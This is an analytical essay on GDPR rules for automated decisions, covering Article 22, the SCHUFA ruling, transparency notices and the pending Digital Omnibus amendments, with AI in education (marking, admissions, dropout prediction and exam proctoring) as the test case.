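# Algorithmic Transparency under the GDPR: Data Use, Consent and Recourse in Automated Decisions, with Education as the Test

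## The regulation and the uses of AI in education

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of personal information. Since 25 May 2018 it has applied to companies, public authorities, schools and universities. Under the GDPR, an organisation that leaves an important decision about a person to an algorithm needs a permitted ground, has to tell the person about it, and in most cases has to let the person contest the result. Lawyers and computer scientists usually discuss these duties under the heading of algorithmic transparency.

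Schools and universities use AI programs to mark essays, sort applicants and watch candidates during exams. Education is a demanding test of the GDPR's rules because students can seldom go elsewhere if they dislike the method, many of them are children, and a mark or a rejection can affect a person for years.

### When the GDPR applies

The regulation covers the processing of personal data. Processing means any operation on data, from collecting and storing to comparing and deleting. Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (Article 4(1)). Dewitte, in *AI Meets the GDPR*, stresses that this definition includes information of any content or format, and opinions and assessments as much as facts. The regulation applies to processing that is at least partly automated and to paper records that belong to an ordered filing system (Article 2(1)).

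In 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, and so are the examiner's comments on them. The case arose when Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked to see his script from a professional exam he had failed. The Irish data protection commissioner took the view that exam scripts were not, in general, personal data. The Court ruled under the GDPR's predecessor, which defined personal data in almost the same way. It did not matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, since the body that ran the exam could match the candidate number to a name. It follows that when a program marks essays, both the essays and its assessments of them are personal data.

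According to Dewitte, whether a person is "identifiable" depends on all the means that the organisation or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In the *Breyer* case of 2016, a website operator held visitors' changing IP addresses but could not identify the visitors by itself. The Court still treated the addresses as personal data, because German law gave the operator a way to obtain the internet provider's records, for instance after a cyberattack. A software supplier that receives student numbers instead of names can call its data anonymous only if the students are not identifiable under the same test, and the school cannot call the data anonymous because it keeps the list of names.

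Article 3 extends the regulation to organisations outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American company that watches a student in Lyon through a webcam is therefore covered.

### The people and bodies involved

The data subject is the person the data is about, here usually a pupil, student or applicant. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data, and it owes the data subject most of the GDPR's duties. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. When a university licenses a marking program, the university is normally the controller and the software company its processor, so a student who wants to know how the program reached a mark should ask the university. If the company also uses students' essays to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use.

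Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 4(4) gives performance at work, health, reliability and behaviour among its examples. It doesn't mention performance at school, but the list is open, and using a program to predict exam results is clearly profiling. A profile is an assessment, and there is no decision until a person or a system acts on it.

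Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, one of six grounds in Article 6(1):

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interests of the controller or of another party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them

State schools and public universities mostly rely on the public-interest task as their legal ground for processing data, and public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official work. Consent is one ground among six, and the stricter "explicit" form matters only for particular purposes, such as automated decisions. Writers on educational technology often get this wrong. *Mining for Knowledge, Not Trouble* (Ismayilzada, Karimov and Saarela), for example, treats explicit and informed consent as a general requirement for processing student data.

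### Who says what the rules mean

The GDPR consists of 173 recitals followed by 99 articles. The articles are binding law, and because the GDPR is a regulation, they apply directly in every member state, whereas a directive takes effect through national laws. The recitals form the preamble and give the legislature's reasons. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles; the test of "reasonably likely" means, for example, comes from Recital 26. But the Court of Justice has long held that a preamble is not binding and cannot justify a reading that contradicts an article's wording. Much of the dispute over a right to an explanation concerns this difference in legal force, because an explanation of an individual decision is mentioned only in a recital.

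Enforcement falls first to the supervisory authorities, the independent national bodies that receive complaints, investigate controllers, order them to change or stop their practices, and impose fines. France has the CNIL and Ireland its Data Protection Commission, while Germany has a federal authority and others in the individual states. Representatives of these authorities make up the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party. The Board publishes guidelines and, when national authorities disagree over a draft decision in a cross-border case, issues a decision that binds them. Dewitte classes the guidelines as soft law, not strictly binding but often treated almost as legislation. A controller that ignores them takes a risk, but a court may still interpret the law differently.

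The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what the regulation means. Most cases reach it from a national court that is unsure how to interpret an article. The Court answers that question and the national court then decides the dispute, so the person who started the case can still be waiting for a result after a landmark ruling.

### The provisions that matter

Only a small part of the GDPR bears directly on automated results and the ways of challenging them.

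| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Controllers must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. |
| Article 12 | Information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, especially for children. Controllers must answer requests free of charge, normally within a month. |
| Article 13 | Lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them. |
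| Article 14 | Lists what a controller must tell people when it gets their data elsewhere, for example from a previous school. |
| Article 15 | Lets people ask what data a controller holds about them, receive a copy and learn how it uses the data. |
| Article 22 | Restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and requires safeguards where it allows them. |
| Article 35 | Requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. |
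| Articles 77 to 79 | Provide for complaints to a supervisory authority, and for court action against the authority, the controller or the processor. |
| Articles 80 and 81 | Let non-profit bodies represent people, and coordinate parallel court cases in different member states. |
| Article 82 | Gives a right to compensation for damage, financial or otherwise. |

Rules on automated decisions long predate current AI. France's data protection act of 6 January 1978 forbade courts to base a judgment of human conduct on an automated profile, and forbade public and private bodies to base such a judgment on a profile alone. It also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 took up the idea in Article 15, which gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal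 or significant effects on them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 12 added a right to learn the logic involved. Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the core of Article 15 with some changes. It adds explicit consent to contract and legal authorisation as grounds for allowing an automated decision, and it no longer confines the right to processing that evaluates personal aspects. It also sets out minimum safeguards for decisions based on consent or a contract, giving people the right to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome.

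### Six uses of AI in education

Educational institutions have plenty of data. Ismayilzada and colleagues mention attendance, test scores and online activity, as well as the clicks, study patterns and progress that learning platforms record. How a program turns such data into a result affects how easily the result can be explained. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report prepared for the European Commission, distinguishes knowledge-based systems from data-driven ones. A knowledge-based system follows rules that people wrote, so its developer can point to the rule that produced an output. A data-driven system adjusts a large set of numbers until they fit the patterns in past data, and those numbers do not translate easily into reasons. According to the report, knowledge-based systems were more common in education until generative AI arrived.

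Two of the six uses start from a student's own writing. An automated marking program takes an answer or essay, together with marking criteria or a stock of work that human examiners have already marked, and returns a score, often with comments. A detector of AI-written text may take the same essay and estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote it, or how much of it a model wrote. That estimate describes a statistical resemblance to model-written text. A finding of cheating requires a further decision, and it matters a good deal who makes it and on what other evidence.

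Admissions ranking uses an applicant's school grades, test results and sometimes a personal statement or details of earlier schooling. It produces a score or rank, and places are offered in that order until they run out. Dropout prediction covers students who have already enrolled. The software compares their grades to date, attendance, log-ins to the learning platform and, in some cases, background details such as age or previous education with the records of former students. It returns a risk score or a coloured flag, usually for a tutor or adviser. A high score means that students with similar records often left, but it doesn't show whether this particular student will.

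Exam monitoring, also called proctoring, collects the most intrusive data of the six uses. The software can record webcam video, sound, the screen and keystrokes, and often compares the candidate's face with an identity document. It flags moments it classes as suspicious, such as a second face in the picture or a long look away from the screen, and sometimes gives an overall suspicion score. When it uses face recognition to confirm identity, it processes biometric data, which the GDPR places in a specially protected category.

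Adaptive tutoring is the mildest case. The system takes in a pupil's answers, mistakes and time on each task, estimates what the pupil has mastered, and picks the next exercise. Bellas and colleagues describe tutoring systems that build a personal learning path automatically, some with dashboards where teachers and students can follow progress. No single exercise changes a pupil's prospects, but a path that keeps a child on easy material for a whole year might, and it is not obvious when in that year anyone made that decision.

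### The pending amendment

The text of the GDPR may soon change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws with the stated aim of simplifying them. The package would change the definition of personal data and the duties to inform people and give them access to their data. Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that it would also change the test of whether an automated decision is necessary. Digital-rights groups consider the proposed simplification a weakening of the law. The European Data Protection Board welcomed some of the simplifications but objected to others, especially the narrower definition of personal data.

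The proposal needs the agreement of both the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The governments rejected the Commission's approach to when the GDPR applies. They kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names by codes, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). This concession may be smaller than it looks, because a Council draft of early October still allowed coded data to count as non-personal in the hands of certain recipients, which could include an educational software company. *EU-Staaten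 entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes that draft. The Council also wants lighter information duties in some "low risk" situations, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Parliament has yet to take a position, and its two lead negotiators are far apart. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party has called for real deregulation. In October both Ströbele Romero and Rudl gave February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position, and the three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission can begin only after that. In the most recent report, *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* of 19 November 2026, Alexandersson (2026) counted 1,840 proposed amendments before the two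 responsible committees and found no date set for a vote in committee or in the full Parliament, so the February date could slip.

A separate set of amendments, to the EU's AI Act, has moved faster than the GDPR proposal. Parliament approved these amendments in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), but that vote did not advance the GDPR proposal. For now, a student who receives an automated result has the rights in the GDPR as adopted in 2016.

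## When a decision counts as automated

A student can use Article 22 against an automated result only if the result is a decision, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects on the student or affects the student in a similarly significant way. If any of these conditions isn't met, the controller doesn't need one of the special grounds in Article 22(2), and Article 22 doesn't oblige it to offer a human review. The rest of the GDPR still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that reviewed the case law, counts fairness, a legal basis and the general duties of transparency among the rules for all automated decisions.

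### The three conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision". In Recital 71, the term includes "measures" that evaluate personal aspects of someone, and the examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Under such a broad definition, a mark or a risk score can be a decision even if the university calls it a recommendation. Adaptive tutoring fits less well, because it is hard to say which of the software's many small choices is the decision.

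Most disputes are about the words "solely automated", as the law firm Law & More observes in *Automated decision-making*. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines (WP251), revised in February 2018 and later endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A secretary who merely clicks "approve" therefore does not take a rejection out of Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. This excludes a seminar tutor who may only forward complaints to the exam office, and a lecturer who sees the program's score but not the essay. The Working Party also expected controllers to record in their impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

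Spain's supervisory authority has worked out the test in more detail, according to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*. It asks whether reviewers understand the system's capabilities and limits, whether anyone puts them under pressure, and whether the information reaches them in time to act on it. Time is a problem in education, where a lecturer with 300 scripts and two days may not change any marks despite having full formal authority over them.

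Courts have also examined how human review works in practice, beyond the formal arrangements. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the closures, but the court found that the company had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. But the test concerns only the reviewer's position and conduct, so a reviewer can pass it and still miss the machine's errors.

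A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include the cancellation of a contract, which *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also cites. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the Working Party looked at whether a decision could strongly affect a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination, and it named university admission as an example. Failing a degree or losing a place at university plainly qualifies, as did the grades that an algorithm adjusted for English school-leavers in 2020, but a weekly vocabulary quiz does not. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a place in a lower maths set, which a school can reverse next term but often doesn't.

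### SCHUFA

The leading case on all three conditions concerns a loan. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting how likely a person is to meet their payments. *SCHUFA case*, by the law firm TLT, reports that a German bank refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ on the basis of her score. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score but outlined its method only in broad terms, according to another law firm, William Fry. SCHUFA treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

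OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined to act against SCHUFA. She sued the authority in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice whether an agency that calculates a score is making an automated decision, even though a bank decides on the loan.

The Court answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect people as well as acts with legal effects, and because recital 71 mentions measures. The scoring was also automated and clearly profiling. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore significantly affected the applicant, although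 only the bank could refuse her the loan.

The Court then considered the narrower reading, under which the score only prepares a decision and the bank's refusal is the sole decision. The agency knows how it calculated the score, but it would not have to tell OQ about the logic involved because it had made no decision. The bank might have to tell her but would generally not have the information. The Court saw a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them. I find no good answer to this in SCHUFA's defence.

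The Court accordingly held that the agency's automated scoring is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It did not say how much reliance on the score meets that test. One could measure how often the outcome follows the score, as the Wiesbaden finding suggests, or how much weight the reviewer gives it. These measures can give different results. A lecturer who carefully watches every recording that a program flags may agree with it nine times in ten because the program is accurate, even though she makes up her own mind each time. A high rate of agreement is a reason to look closely at the review, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to exercise independent judgment.

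### A prohibition, or a right to invoke

Article 22 appears to restrict automated decisions even when nobody objects to them. Some lawyers concluded that it works like a right to object, so that a controller may automate until somebody complains, because Article 22(1) is worded as a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and is in the chapter on the rights of the data subject. But Article 22(2) allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, and requiring consent beforehand would have little point if the decision were lawful until the person objected.

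The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a general prohibition, and the Court agreed in SCHUFA. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions* that this is a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke. A university that rejects applicants by software without a permitted ground therefore breaks the law from the first rejection, even if the applicants never learn that software was involved. A supervisory authority can act without a complaint from any of them. Fines can be large, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

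### The permitted grounds

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

These apply in addition to the ordinary legal basis under Article 6. A public university may process applications as a task in the public interest, but that task alone does not allow it to leave the decisions to a program.

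The Working Party interpreted the contract ground narrowly. A controller has to show that no less intrusive method would be effective, and saving money is not enough. The Working Party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A private university or an online course provider could try the same argument. State schools usually have no contract with their pupils, and consent is seldom valid because students usually can't freely refuse. Public education therefore relies mostly on legislation to permit automated decisions.

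Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law, so a general statute requiring universities to select by merit is unlikely to be enough. Germany's federal act on administrative procedure allows a fully automated administrative decision only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. German courts give examiners a margin of judgement in assessing essays, so fully automated essay marking would be very hard to justify under that rule.

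In SCHUFA, the Court also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must respect the GDPR's principles and its rules on legal bases. Such a law must not pre-empt the balancing of interests, according to the summary in Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The Court doubted whether the German provision on credit scoring met this standard but left the question to the Wiesbaden court. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case returned there.

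Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and biometric data used to identify someone. Such decisions are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. The contract ground is therefore never enough on its own. Schools can run into this limit unintentionally, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact are also sensitive. Absence records used in a dropout model, for example, may reveal medical appointments or religious holidays.

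### Children

According to recital 71, a measure of this kind "should not concern a child". But recitals are not binding and Article 22 itself has no age limit, so it is hard to argue that the GDPR completely bans automated decisions about children. Still, a school cannot simply ignore the recital, because the Court relied on it when it read "decision" broadly in SCHUFA.

The Working Party saw no absolute prohibition on automated decisions about children, but recommended that controllers should not, as a rule, use the grounds in Article 22(2) to justify them. It allowed for exceptions, for instance to protect a child's welfare. A school would therefore need a specific reason why the decision has to be automated, and speed is a poor one. The GDPR does not define a child. If the usual limit of 18 applies, two classmates who sit the same final exam can fall on different sides of the recommendation.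 The exam board's only workable course is then to treat both as children.

### Four cases from education

If a program marks the essays in a final exam and the grades go straight onto the students' records, each grade is clearly an automated decision. No examiner has considered the essay, and a fail denies the student a qualification. If examiners re-mark a sample of the scripts, the grades outside the sample are still automated decisions, because no human has considered them.

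A machine-marked multiple-choice exam is more debatable. The program only compares answers with a key that the examiners wrote, so one can argue that it carries out their decision instead of making its own. The IAPP raises this distinction about Article 22 generally. The better view is that Article 22 still applies, because its wording covers any automated processing, however simple, and nobody considers the individual student's result. Britain's data protection authority, applying rules derived from the GDPR, gives such an exam as an example of automated decision-making.

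A dropout score that goes to a tutor is the most disputed of the four cases. If the tutor rings the student and offers help, the effect is probably too slight for Article 22, even if the tutor follows the score mechanically. If the university uses the score to refuse re-enrolment or withdraw a grant, the effect is significant, and whether Article 22 applies depends on what the tutor or committee does with the score. Less visibly, when support is scarce, students with a reassuring score may get none, and a student whose risk the model underestimated can lose a year as a result.

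Austria's public employment service developed AMAS, an algorithm that sorts jobseekers by their chances of finding work, while counsellors keep the final say over what support each person gets. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) examine whether AMAS makes decisions under Article 22. The Federal Administrative Court had found that the counsellors' role was enough to keep the system outside the article. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, because the answer depended on how far the algorithm's result actually determined the counsellors' choices. The case shows that the reasoning in SCHUFA also applies to public services, so a university cannot assume that a tutor's nominal freedom to decide keeps a system outside Article 22.

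In exam monitoring, whether a decision counts as automated usually depends on the human review. If a lecturer watches the flagged recording, knows that people look away from a screen for innocent reasons, and can dismiss the flag, her finding of misconduct is a human decision. If she sees only a suspicion score and passes it on to a disciplinary board that trusts her judgement, neither she nor the board has reviewed the flag. Portugal's supervisory authority raised this problem in 2021, when it examined a higher-education institution's plans to monitor online exams. Lecturers were to make the final decision, but the authority warned that without clear guidance on interpreting the scores, they might just confirm the system's conclusions.

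Some monitoring programs act before any lecturer is involved. If the software locks a candidate out because it fails to match her face with her identity card, she misses the exam, and a later review of the recording does not undo that. The lockout looks like an automated decision in its own right. It is also based on biometric data, so Article 22(4) applies.

An admissions committee that approves a ranked list of 4,000 applicants in one vote has made no individual decisions. The Working Party gives university admission as an example of a decision with a significant effect, and the members have not looked at the applicants' data, so the rejections are automated decisions despite the committee's approval. Choosing the criteria and their weights gives the committee real influence over the rule, but not over its application to a particular person, and WP251 requires the reviewer to consider the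 relevant data. Mixed procedures are harder to classify. If the committee reads the 300 files closest to the cut-off and relies on the software's ranking for the others, the natural reading is that Article 22 covers only the others. An applicant can't know which group she was in unless the university tells her.

*When is a decision automated*, a study that compares the legal categories with how public administrations use automation, points to an underlying difficulty in the GDPR, whose special protection depends on whether a decision is "solely automated". A small change in procedure can add or remove that protection while the program and its influence stay almost the same.

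### Scores from suppliers

SCHUFA matters most to the many institutions that buy their scores. A supplier can no longer rely on the argument that it only provides information and the customer makes the decision. If the supplier is only a processor, the university is responsible for both the scoring and the final decision, and it needs a contract that requires the supplier to hand over whatever students are entitled to know.

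A company that designs its own test, scores applicants by its own method and sells the results to many universities is a controller, in a position much closer to SCHUFA's. If universities draw strongly on its scores, it needs its own ground under Article 22(2), because the duty to comply falls on the producer of the score as well as its customer, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Oddly, this makes the company's obligations depend on its customers' behaviour. The same score may be an automated decision if a university follows it blindly, but only information if the university reads every file. The company can't tell from its own records how customers use the score, so it has to find out.

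### The proposed changes to Article 22

The Digital Omnibus would change Article 22's framing as a right and its test for when a decision is necessary for a contract. The Commission and the Council differ on both changes.

| Version | Form of the rule | Contract ground |
|---|---|---|
| In force | A right not to be subject to an automated decision, with three exceptions | The decision must be necessary for the contract. |
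| Commission, November 2025 | Automated decisions are allowed, but only on one of the three grounds | The decision must be necessary, "regardless of whether" it could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means. |
| Council drafts, April to June 2026 | Keeps the right and the prohibition with limited exceptions | The article stays as it is; a recital explains that automation need not be the only way to take the decision. |

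The Council's first compromise text, of February 2026, dropped the change to Article 22, which the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Presidency, the member state chairing the talks, brought the change back in a milder form. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), stresses the "rights-based nature" of the present provision and leaves the wording of the three grounds unchanged. The article therefore omits the Commission's "regardless of whether" clause, but recital 38 keeps much of its substance. The May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains that recital, and a further Presidency note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no change to the article or the recital in June.

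Ireland took over the Presidency in July, and drafting continued until the ambassadors agreed the final mandate on 21 October. One late change to the GDPR part calls for a Commission report on the obligations of small companies, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The June wording shows the direction the governments had taken, but it may differ from the final text. In Parliament, the joint draft report of June 2026 largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

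The change to the contract ground would matter most in private education. Today, a private university with enough lecturers to mark its exams would struggle to show that automated marking is necessary. Under the Commission's text, having those lecturers would no longer count against the university. The Council's recital supports the same result less strongly, because the article itself would stay the same and a court would still have to interpret it. A state school without a contract would gain nothing from either version and would still need a law that allows automated decisions.

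## What people must be told about the use of their data

Even where a lecturer's review keeps a decision outside Article 22, the university must still tell students what it does with their data, without waiting for a request. A student who wants to know more can ask under Article 15.

The duty to inform people follows from the principle of transparency in Article 5(1)(a). Under Recital 39, people should know that an organisation is collecting and using data about them, and to what extent. Articles 13 and 14 each list the information that the controller must provide, and Article 12 governs its form. Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to prove that it complied, so a university should keep a record of which notice its students received and when.

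### The contents and the deadline

Under Article 13, the controller must tell people its name and contact details, those of its data protection officer (who monitors compliance inside the organisation), the purposes and legal basis of the processing, who will receive the data, and any transfer outside the EU. It must also say how long it will keep the data, what rights people have, where they can complain, and whether they have to supply the data. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must name them, and if it relies on consent, it must say that people can withdraw it.

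Article 14, which covers data obtained from sources other than the person concerned, has almost the same list as Article 13 but adds the categories and source of the data. Article 13 leaves out the categories, presumably because people know what data they have provided. But the Article 29 Working Party also applied Article 13 to data that a controller collects by observing someone, and people using a learning platform often don't know what it collects this way. A student who knows that she uploaded an essay may not know that the platform also logged how long she kept the reading open. A university could follow the list in Article 13 exactly without telling her about the logging, though Article 5(1)(a) would make the omission hard to defend.

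Article 13 requires the controller to inform people when it collects their data. Article 14 allows a reasonable period of up to one month, or less if the controller contacts the person or passes the data on sooner. Both articles also require the controller to inform people again before it uses their data for a new purpose. If a university has recorded log-ins to keep its platform secure and now wants to use them to predict dropout, the notice students received at enrolment is no longer enough.

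Article 13 has one exception, for information the person already has. Article 14 has several more, for example where informing people would take disproportionate effort or where a law expressly provides for the controller to obtain the data. National law can restrict the duty to inform further under Article 23, as the CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes in *Informing data subjects*.

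### Plain language, and language for children

Articles 13 and 14 require too much information to fit in the concise notice that Article 12 demands, so regulators divide the notice into layers. The CNIL recommends putting the controller's identity, the purposes and people's rights in the first layer and the complete information elsewhere. The Working Party wanted the first layer to also include whatever would affect people most or surprise them. A dropout score belongs in the first layer because it does both.

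When processing is aimed at children, recital 58 calls for language clear and plain enough for a child to understand easily. The GDPR sets no reading age and prescribes no test. The Working Party suggested trying out texts on panels of readers, which is easier for a school than for most controllers because its pupils are already there. It also held that children keep their own right to information when a parent has consented for them, although the notice can address the parents if the children are too young to read. A secondary school will probably need more than one version, since an eleven-year-old may not understand a text that suits a sixteen-year-old.

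### What automated decisions add

Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) impose an extra duty for automated decisions, in the same words. The controller must disclose that it takes such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. The Working Party recommended giving real examples of possible effects. Because this information is due before any decision exists, it can only describe how the system works in general. There is a separate dispute over whether a student can later demand the reasons for her own result.

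The extra duty applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers. For other profiling, such as a dropout score that a tutor uses only to offer help, the articles do not expressly require controllers to explain the logic. Under Recital 60, however, controllers should still tell people about profiling and its consequences, and the Working Party considered it good practice to give the fuller information.

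The university itself judges whether its human review is real, and uses that judgment to decide what to put in the notice. If it wrongly believes that its tutors make the decisions, it will leave out the information a student would need to show that they don't.

### A model notice for a dropout model

Suppose the University of Velden, a fictional public university, estimates each student's risk of dropping out from activity on its learning platform. Tutors receive the scores and decide whether to offer help. A short notice could read as follows.

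| Text of the notice | Provision |
|---|---|
| The University of Velden uses a computer program to estimate how likely you are to leave your course early. We do this so that your tutor can offer help in time. | 13(1)(a) and (c): controller and purpose |
| You can reach us, and our data protection officer, at the Student Office, 1 College Square. | 13(1)(a) and (b): contact details |
| The Higher Education Act gives us the task of supporting students. This is our legal basis. | 13(1)(c): legal basis |
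| The program uses your log-ins, the dates on which you hand in work, and your quiz marks. | 5(1)(a): transparency about the data |
| It also uses your school-leaving grades, which the national admissions service sent us. | 14(1)(d) and 14(2)(f): category and source |
| Each Monday your tutor sees your score, from 0 to 100. The company Lernwerk runs the program for us and stores the data in Ireland. | 13(1)(e): recipients |
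| A high score means that many earlier students with similar records left. It can be wrong about you. Your tutor may invite you to a meeting. The score does not affect your marks, your grant or your place. | Recital 60: profiling and its consequences |
| We delete your scores and activity records at the end of each academic year, and your school grades when you leave. | 13(2)(a): storage period |
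| You have to use the platform to take your course. Without it you cannot hand in work. | 13(2)(e): whether the student must supply the data |
| You can ask to see your data, to have them corrected or deleted, or to have us limit their use. | 13(2)(b): rights |
| **You can object to the scoring at any time.** | 13(2)(b) and 21(4): right to object |
| If you think we are breaking the law, you can complain to the national data protection authority. | 13(2)(d): complaint |

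The right to object has its own line because Article 21(4) requires controllers to present it separately from other information. The university does not rely on consent or transfer data outside the EU, so the notice does not mention withdrawing consent or such transfers. Article 14 requires most of the same information for the school grades, and the same sentences provide it.

Suppose a national law let the university stop a student's grant automatically when the score is high. The university would have to replace the reassurance about grants with something like this: "If your score is 80 or more on 1 March, our program stops your grant for the next term. No member of staff looks at your case first. Late work raises the score most, followed by low quiz marks and long gaps between log-ins." Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require all of this. Students learn about the decision and its consequences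 from the threshold and the lost grant, and they learn part of the logic involved from the ranking of the factors.

Compare a notice of a more familiar kind:

> We may use information about how you use our services to improve your learning experience, including with the help of smart technologies. We may share information with trusted partners and keep it for as long as necessary. For more details, please see our policies.

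A student could not tell from this text that a tutor receives a weekly estimate of her chances of leaving. The word "may" leaves open whether the university does any of it. "Improve your learning experience" could mean a new font or a risk score, and "trusted partners" could be anyone. "As long as necessary" gives neither a period nor a criterion for setting one. Nothing in the text is false, but it omits the legal basis, the school grades and their source, the student's rights, the data protection officer and the supervisory authority.

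### What organisations tell people in practice

*Please understand we cannot provide further information* (Wulf and Seizov, 2022) compares what people want to know about automated processing with what organisations tell them. Wulf and Seizov first surveyed 835 British respondents, recruited through a company that finds participants for academic studies. Their average age was just under 37, 66% were women and 57% had been to university. More than half did not know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them. About 65% thought businesses should not be allowed to use AI to make decisions about people without informing them, while 17% would have allowed it.

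The researchers also asked how much detail people wanted. Knowing that an algorithm was in use was enough for 21%, while another 20% also wanted to know its basic logic. A further 44% wanted the logic and the personal data used in the decision, and 15% wanted the program code as well. In total, 59% wanted to know which data the algorithm used, which is not on Article 13's list.

For the second part of the study, the researchers and their colleagues wrote to 100 companies and public bodies that held data on them as customers or users, and asked how each used AI and automated decisions. The sample included 11 of Germany's 100 largest companies and 10 of the largest American ones, as well as airlines, banks, insurers, tax offices and police authorities. It did not cover education. The replies are only indirect evidence about standing notices because they were answers to requests, but 32 organisations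 simply copied or referred to their privacy policy. Only 46 addressed the specific questions.

The average reply was 655 words long, or about 2,380 including the privacy policies that most organisations cited. One German online newspaper's disclosure was more than 19,000 words long. Wulf and Seizov judged the language to be transparent in half the disclosures, partly transparent in 32 and not transparent in 18. Booking.com's was among the worst. The company promised to delete recorded phone calls after a limited time unless it had a legitimate interest in keeping them longer, and to take "suitable measures" if it made automated decisions, but it did not specify the time, the interest or the measures.

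One of their good examples, from the meal-kit company HelloFresh, is less reassuring than they suggest. The company explained in simple words that it chose offers for customers based on the number of boxes they had received and the orders they had paused. But it also told them that automated decision-making is "also known as profiling". That is wrong, and a customer who believed it would misunderstand when Article 22 applies. Rating the language of an explanation does not detect this kind of error.

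The survey used a convenience sample, as the authors acknowledge, and concerned online shopping, so its percentages do not carry over to schools. Still, the organisations had an average of 38,000 employees, and many had legal departments. It would be surprising if a secondary school with a part-time data protection officer did much better.

Regulators have begun to examine transparency more systematically. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, reviews five years of the regulator's work supervising AI products. It treats transparency as a separate topic, alongside legal basis, children and automated decisions. The report covers a unit that multinational technology companies consult voluntarily before launch, when it can still influence a product's design. This matters to education mainly indirectly, because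 a school can hardly describe a product well if its maker never planned for that.

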